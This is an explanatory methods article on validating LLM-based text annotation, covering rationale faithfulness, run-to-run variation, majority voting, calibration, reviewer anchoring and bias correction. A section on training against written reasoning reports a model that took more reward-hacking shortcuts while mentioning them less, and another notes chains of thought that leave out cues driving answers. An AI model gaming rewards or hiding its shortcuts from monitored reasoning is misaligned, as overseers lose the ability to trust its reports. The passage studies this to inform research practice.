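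Their other argument is less convincing. They sampled many chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains mentions the cue. For one model and the professor cue, this rose to nearly 90% with 16 chains, which they interpret as a sign that single chains are merely incomplete. But if each chain independently has a probability $q$ of mentioning the cue, the chance of at least one mention is

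$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

and with $k = 16$, a $q$ of only 0.13 gives 89%. An analyst who stores one rationale per message would still miss the cue 87% of the time. For the two other kinds of cue, more samples hardly helped.

The stronger defence of written reasoning depends on the difficulty of the problem. When a problem has more dependent steps than a model can carry out in one pass, the intermediate results have to appear in the text, so the model can't easily leave them out. AQuA fits this pattern, since its answers depended heavily on the written steps. A model can easily use a cue such as "the professor thinks it's C" without mentioning it, because using the cue requires no steps. Young notes that researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the related argument in 2025 that reasoning can be informative even when it isn't fully faithful.

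This defence applies to some structured analysis. If a grading scheme has eight criteria and several deductions, the running total in the reasoning probably produced the final grade. The defence is much weaker for a single judgement about whether a message is sarcastic, because the model needs no intermediate results.

### Training that removed the words

Training can make written reasoning less informative. One run at Google exposed the model's written reasoning to the training process, so training could make the model less likely to write certain things there. The concern was reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

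Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results of the run, which was small and not part of any released model. During training, the model used 61% fewer words related to hacking, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the change.

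If the 26% rise roughly reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The silent ones rose about fourfold, from about 11 to 46, which is the more worrying result. The ones the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% figure counts words, so it doesn't mean that the model stopped mentioning 61% of the shortcuts it had mentioned before.

A labelling pipeline can produce a similar effect without any training. For example, the software might reject every record whose rationale mentions the sender, and retry until the rationale no longer does. If the sender's name affects the labels, it will still affect them, but the researcher will have deleted the only evidence. It is better to remove the name from the prompt and keep the rejected records.

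### What a stored rationale can support

Rationales are good for finding misread definitions, even when they aren't faithful. When Dunivin revised the Du Bois codebook, GPT-4's justifications only had to suggest a possible problem, because Dunivin could then test that guess with the new labels.

Quoted evidence is also worth storing because it helps a person decide whether the label is defensible under the codebook, which is often all a project needs. A rationale that contradicts its label or breaks a rule is a good reason to recheck the message, but a persuasive rationale is a much weaker reason to accept the label and may sway the person checking it.

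A rationale can't prove why the model chose the label. Suppose a researcher wants to report that the model treats conditional offers as empty talk because of the condition. The researcher could delete "if you all do" from the messages, run them again several times and count how many labels change. This would be better evidence than a hundred rationales that mention the condition. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied this kind of experiment to explanations of models' behaviour on ordinary prompts, and found cases in which the chain of thought omitted important parts of the decision. Baig and colleagues did something similar when they removed the original question from their judges' prompts.

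The written reasoning also can't rule out influences that should play no part in the label. If a student complains that a model marked an essay down because of the name on it, the stored rationale can help a teacher decide whether the grade is fair under the marking scheme, but it can't show that the name had no effect, even if it covers only the essay. To test for an effect, the school would have to grade many essays again under different names and compare the scores.

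## Repeated runs, confidence and human disagreement

A comparison of grades under different names means little unless the school knows how many grades would have changed anyway. Repeating a request is also a common way to judge how far to trust a label, but it measures only one of four properties that people call reliability:

| Property | Test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Send the same request again | The label may be wrong every time |
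| Robustness to wording | Reword the prompt but keep its content | The label may be wrong in every version |
| Agreement with people | Compare with labels from people who haven't seen the model's | The people may share a misreading |
| Calibration | Check that about 80% of labels with 80% confidence are right | The confidence may not separate easy texts from hard ones |

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. On the public goods statements, Çelebi and Penczynski found that three generations of GPT models agreed closely with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.48 for the annotators, though the models didn't have to label the contested statements. Even if the models agreed perfectly, they could share a reading of "promise" that the annotators would reject.

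Rewording a prompt usually changes more labels than rerunning it. *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024) compared the two for GPT-4, PaLM 2 and MPT, and changing the prompt reduced agreement more than rerunning it did for all three models. Çelebi and Penczynski found that a detailed codebook reduces this sensitivity to wording.

### Why a temperature of 0 isn't enough

Greedy decoding can return different labels on repeated runs, although in principle it returns the same one every time. This can happen because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

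Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which numbers are added. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) lists batch size among the causes of variation at temperature 0. *Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) adds silent model updates and expert routing, which sends each token through only part of the network. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3 8B produced the same output every time when the researchers ran it on their own hardware without the usual speed optimizations.

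Rounding differences are tiny, so they rarely matter unless the top tokens have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they hardly affect token probabilities near 0 or 1 but can noticeably shift those between 0.2 and 0.8. With greedy decoding, they change the output only if the top two tokens are almost tied.

A chain of thought gives repeated runs more opportunities to diverge. A direct answer may depend on a single token, whereas 200 tokens of reasoning may include several near-ties between candidate tokens, and one different word can lead to a different argument. Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs were less stable, but this is only a correlation, since harder questions may cause both long outputs and unstable answers.

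### Where the figure of 8 to 12% comes from

Çelebi and Penczynski write that studies with 30 to 50 runs per item found that 8 to 12% of classifications change. Elsewhere in the same paper they give 2 to 12%. Both times they cite Atil and colleagues and Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*. Neither study gives 8 to 12% as a main result, and their actual results vary far more:

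| Task | Model and runs | Items with the same answer in every run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence forward-looking? (2 labels) | GPT-4o mini, 50 | 96.2 |
| Stance of a central bank statement (5 labels) | GPT-4o mini, 50 | 55.7 |
| Logical deduction (3 options) | GPT-4o, 10 | 99.6 |
| College mathematics (4 options) | GPT-4o, 10 | 50.0 |

The last two rows come from Atil and colleagues, who ran multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly ten times. Only Wang and Wang studied text annotation with 50 runs.

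The share of items that ever change also depends on the number of runs. If a message has a 1% chance of getting a different label on each run, the chance of at least one different label in 50 runs is about 40%. A researcher who plans a single rerun needs to know how often two runs differ, which follows from kappa:

$$1 - p_o = (1 - \kappa)(1 - p_e)$$

For the forward-looking sentences, GPT-4o mini had a kappa of 0.97 and applied the label to 24% of sentences. At that rate, two runs would agree by chance on about 63% of sentences, so a kappa of 0.97 means they differ on about 1%. Nearly 4% of sentences changed label at least once in 50 runs. For the central bank statements, kappa was 0.86 for GPT-4o mini and 0.91 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so two runs differ on at most 14% and 9% of statements, respectively. A figure of 8 to 12% is therefore plausible for a difficult task with five labels but much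 too high for an easy one with two.

Neither study prompted the models to reason step by step, so their figures may understate the variation in a pipeline with a reasoning step. That variation is easy to measure directly by running a few hundred messages through the pipeline twice.

### Voting over several chains of thought

Self-consistency makes deliberate use of this variation:

1. Sample $k$ chains of thought for the same prompt, at a temperature above 0.
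2. Extract the final answer from each chain and ignore the reasoning.
3. Return the most common answer.

The share of chains that end in "promise" estimates the total probability of that label over all the chains the model might write. Voting then picks the label with the highest estimate.

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which samples several reasoning chains and takes the most common final answer, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). With worked examples in the prompt and 40 chains per problem, it raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. When the prompt used only "Let's think step by step" instead of examples, self-consistency raised accuracy from 43% to about 69%. Voting works well for arithmetic because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while correct solutions all reach the same number.

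With two labels, every wrong vote goes to the same wrong label. If each of five independent runs is right with probability $q$, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j} q^j (1-q)^{5-j}$$

For $q = 0.7$, this gives 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84%. For $q = 0.4$, it gives 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010, or about 32%. Voting therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. If the model usually misreads conditional offers as empty talk, a majority vote of five runs will misread them more often than a single run.

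The 84% also doesn't apply to a model that labels 70% of messages correctly overall. Suppose half of the messages are plain statements, with $q = 0.9$, and half are conditional offers, with $q = 0.4$. Voting raises accuracy on the plain statements to 99% but lowers it on the offers to 32%, so overall accuracy rises only from 65.0% to 65.4%. If the model gives a message the same label every time, voting changes nothing. Errors in different runs are correlated because the runs share the model, the codebook and the message, so voting over five runs helps much less than voting among five independent coders.

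Wang and Wang found both effects when they compared single runs with majority votes on sentences from financial news on which the 50 runs had disagreed. Voting over a few runs raised GPT-4o mini's F1 score from about 0.75 to 0.84 but lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's from about 0.29 to below 0.23, as one would expect from a model that is usually wrong on such sentences. The sizes of these changes are doubtful, because nearly all the sentences were neutral and the researchers added synthetic data to balance the labels. In Tseng and colleagues' test on expert annotation, voting over five chains did little more than cancel the small loss from the trigger phrase.

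### What disagreement between runs can show

Keeping only the winning label discards how the votes split, which may be more useful than the label itself. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of labelling "I'd probably go all in" a promise. There is then a 91% chance that five runs won't all agree. The researcher can send messages with split votes to a person and store the vote count with the label.

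*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a project that classified 3,850 pieces of text from UK police incident logs five times each, for four types of vulnerability, at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers used the variation between runs to find cases near the boundary between two labels.

Agreement between runs is weak evidence that a label is right. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) sorts answers by whether they are correct and whether they stay the same under changes such as reordering the options. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, no method that relies on agreement can distinguish it from a correct one.

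Agreement between repeated runs is also weak evidence that a text is clear. Wang and Wang grouped the financial news sentences by how well human experts had agreed on their sentiment. On average, at least 96.8% of a model's runs gave a sentence the same label, even in the group where only half of the experts had chosen the most common label. Wang and Wang count this consistency as an advantage, but it is a drawback for a study of contested language, because the finished data set shows no sign that the experts were split. The models ran at temperature 0, which hides most of their uncertainty, so a higher temperature might have revealed more of it.

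### Predicting how people will split

Some researchers want to know how readers split between labels, not just which label most of them choose. If 60 of 100 readers would call a message a promise, a model that gives "promise" a probability of 0.95 and one that gives it 0.60 both score as correct against the majority label, but only the second matches the readers' split.

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the distribution of human labels without showing them repeated labels for the same text. Reasoning trained on problems with checkable answers made the predictions worse, while chain-of-thought prompting improved the predictions of ordinary chat models.

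Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards a model for settling on one answer, which may be why it hurts performance when several labels are defensible. The benefit from chain-of-thought prompting is harder to explain, since written reasoning narrowed the score distributions of LLM judges. One difference is that a judge reasons about which score a text deserves, whereas these models had to reason about how people would differ. A chain of thought can list several readings before it gives the percentages.

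For the chat messages, a researcher could therefore ask the model what share of trained coders would choose each label. Checking the answers requires several human labels per message, because a single agreed label doesn't show how many coders chose each one.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

Where token probabilities aren't available, researchers often ask for a confidence score from 0 to 100 along with the label. To test these scores, they sort the labels into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap:

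$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of labels in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. If a model gives 90% confidence to 100 labels and 70 are right, the gap for that group is 0.20.

Ibrahim and Zaki measured calibration on their social science tasks. The table shows medians over the 15 main tasks:

| Model | Calibration error | Labels with at least 90% confidence (%) | Accuracy on those labels (%) |
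|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19 | 95 |
| Jev | 0.157 | 38 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86 | 64 |

GPT-5.6 Luna gave most of its labels high confidence, and more than a third of those labels were wrong. The Claude models gave high confidence much less often, and those labels were usually right. The study didn't compare reasoning with direct answering, so it can't show whether written reasoning makes stated confidence more or less trustworthy.

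A confidence score can be good on average but useless on one task. On empathy, Jev gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of the items, but only 38% of those labels were right, about the same as its accuracy on the whole task. Yet Jev had the lowest calibration error of all the models on Indian English dialect, where the researchers had expected it to do badly. They recommend checking confidence against a small set of human labels for each concept. In the chat experiment, a score that works for promises might fail for sarcasm.

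Low calibration error isn't enough either. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are no help in deciding which labels to check. That depends more on whether wrong labels get lower scores than right ones. Jev's scores were good enough to save money this way. Keeping its labels above 80% confidence and sending the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a median accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, at 56% of the cost.

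### Reviewers who have seen the model's label

Sending doubtful labels to a person works only if the person judges them independently. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*) tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who produced over 7,000 annotations of quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes about vaccines and health during the pandemic, using a codebook with 20 labels. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

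People took 66 to 79 seconds per quote with the suggestions and 54 seconds without them, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident in their answers with the suggestions.

Annotators' labels moved much closer to GPT-4's when they saw its suggestions. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators independently chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, they accepted 81 to 87%, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The label for people who based their decisions on data was applied to 4 quotes without suggestions and 19 with them. A researcher studying why people got vaccinated could therefore have reported this motive as rare or common, depending on whether the annotators had seen suggestions.

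The same shift distorts evaluation. For identical output, GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its text suggestions.

Some of the accepted suggestions may have been improvements, since a crowdworker can overlook a label in a long codebook. But agreement isn't evidence of improvement once people have seen the model's answer. Experts might also be less influenced by suggestions than crowdworkers. However, Schroeder and colleagues showed people only labels, and adding a fluent rationale could be even more persuasive.

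### Testing the reasoning step on your own texts

A validation for the chat messages could follow these steps:

1. Finish revising the codebook, then draw a random sample of messages that nobody used for the revision.
2. Have at least two people label the sample without seeing the model's output or each other's labels. Keep the individual labels, then settle the reference labels by discussion.
3. Run the model on the sample with the reasoning step and with direct answering, and change nothing else.
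4. Compare the two conditions message by message.
5. Use the human labels to correct the study's final estimates.

With 400 messages and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. If promises are rare, the researcher can sample more of the messages that the model labels as promises, but must then weight them to match their share of the full data set.

McNemar's test suits the fourth step because both conditions label the same messages. Suppose the results are:

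| | Direct answer right | Direct answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right with reasoning | 280 | 42 |
| Wrong with reasoning | 18 | 60 |

Accuracy is 80.5% with reasoning and 74.5% without it. The 340 messages on which both conditions were right or both were wrong don't help to separate them. If reasoning made no difference, the other 60 should split about evenly. With $b$ and $c$ for the two kinds of disagreement, the test statistic is

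$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(42 - 18)^2}{60} = 9.6$$

A value this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. A test that treated the results as two separate samples of 400 would give about 4%, because it would not account for both conditions using the same easy and hard messages. When $b + c$ is below about 25, an exact binomial calculation is safer.

Run-to-run noise adds disagreements in both directions, so it makes a real effect harder to detect but doesn't favour either condition. This is why Çelebi and Penczynski used the test throughout their study. The test assumes that the items are independent, which is doubtful for chat data. Their 1,494 statements came from only 719 messages, and players in the same group influence each other. Repeatedly resampling whole groups and recalculating the difference would give a more realistic margin of error.

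The test also compares only accuracy. On Ibrahim and Zaki's dialect task, Jev was right and the best language model wrong on 106 items, while the reverse was true on 40, which gives a test statistic of about 30. But Jev's lead in macro-F1 was only 4.2 points and not statistically significant. A researcher who cares about a rare label should check its precision and recall separately.

### Correcting the final estimates

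The fifth step matters most if the model's errors lean in one direction. Suppose the model labels 30% of 10,000 messages as promises. In the random sample of 400, it labels 31% as promises and the human reference labels give 25%. A simple correction adds the average difference in the sample to the model's overall figure:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

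Here $f$ is 1 if the model's label is "promise" and 0 otherwise, and $y$ is defined the same way for the human label. The corrected estimate is 30% − 6% = 24%. It is unbiased however inaccurate the model's labels are, provided the sample is random and the human labels define the right answer.

The model's labels may add less precision than their number suggests. If the model disagrees with the human labels on 56 of the 400 messages, combining both sets of labels gives a margin of error of about 3.7 points, compared with 4.2 for the 400 human labels alone. The model's labels on the other 9,600 messages help more when the model is more accurate.

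Comparisons between groups need a separate correction for each group. If the model misses more promises in some groups than in others, applying the same average correction to every group would leave the differences between them wrong.

### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

Two studies of financial texts seem to disagree about how much variation between runs matters. Wang and Wang simulated regressions that used the length of summaries written by GPT-4o mini, and reached the correct conclusion about statistical significance 97% of the time despite this variation. Kim, in an undated talk abstract, reports that measures based on a single run can give unstable coefficients and spurious significance. Wang and Wang's simulation treated one set of model outputs as the truth, so its result is reassuring only about repeatability and couldn't reveal errors that every run shares.

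In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models and several prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the model labels and checked whether the conclusions matched those from human labels. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models, and about half were wrong with small models. The errors included finding effects that weren't there, missing real ones, and getting the direction of an effect wrong.

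More accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions but didn't eliminate them, and the risk was highest for results near the significance threshold. Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying a few models and paraphrased prompts. A researcher can do the same by accident. For example, a difference between two groups of players might be significant with "Let's think step by step" but not with direct answering. Both prompts are easy to defend, but if a paper mentions only one, readers can't tell that the result depends on the prompt.

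Baumann and colleagues found that human labels gave important protection against false positives. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also reduced false positives, but they missed more real effects. That trade-off is reasonable when a false finding would do more harm than a missed one.

It also helps to use the validation sample to choose the model, prompt and number of runs before looking at how the labels relate to the study's outcome. The researcher can then repeat the final analysis with a few other reasonable prompts and report all the results. Wang and Wang recommend stating how many runs a study used and how it combined them, and Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard for articles and replication packages.
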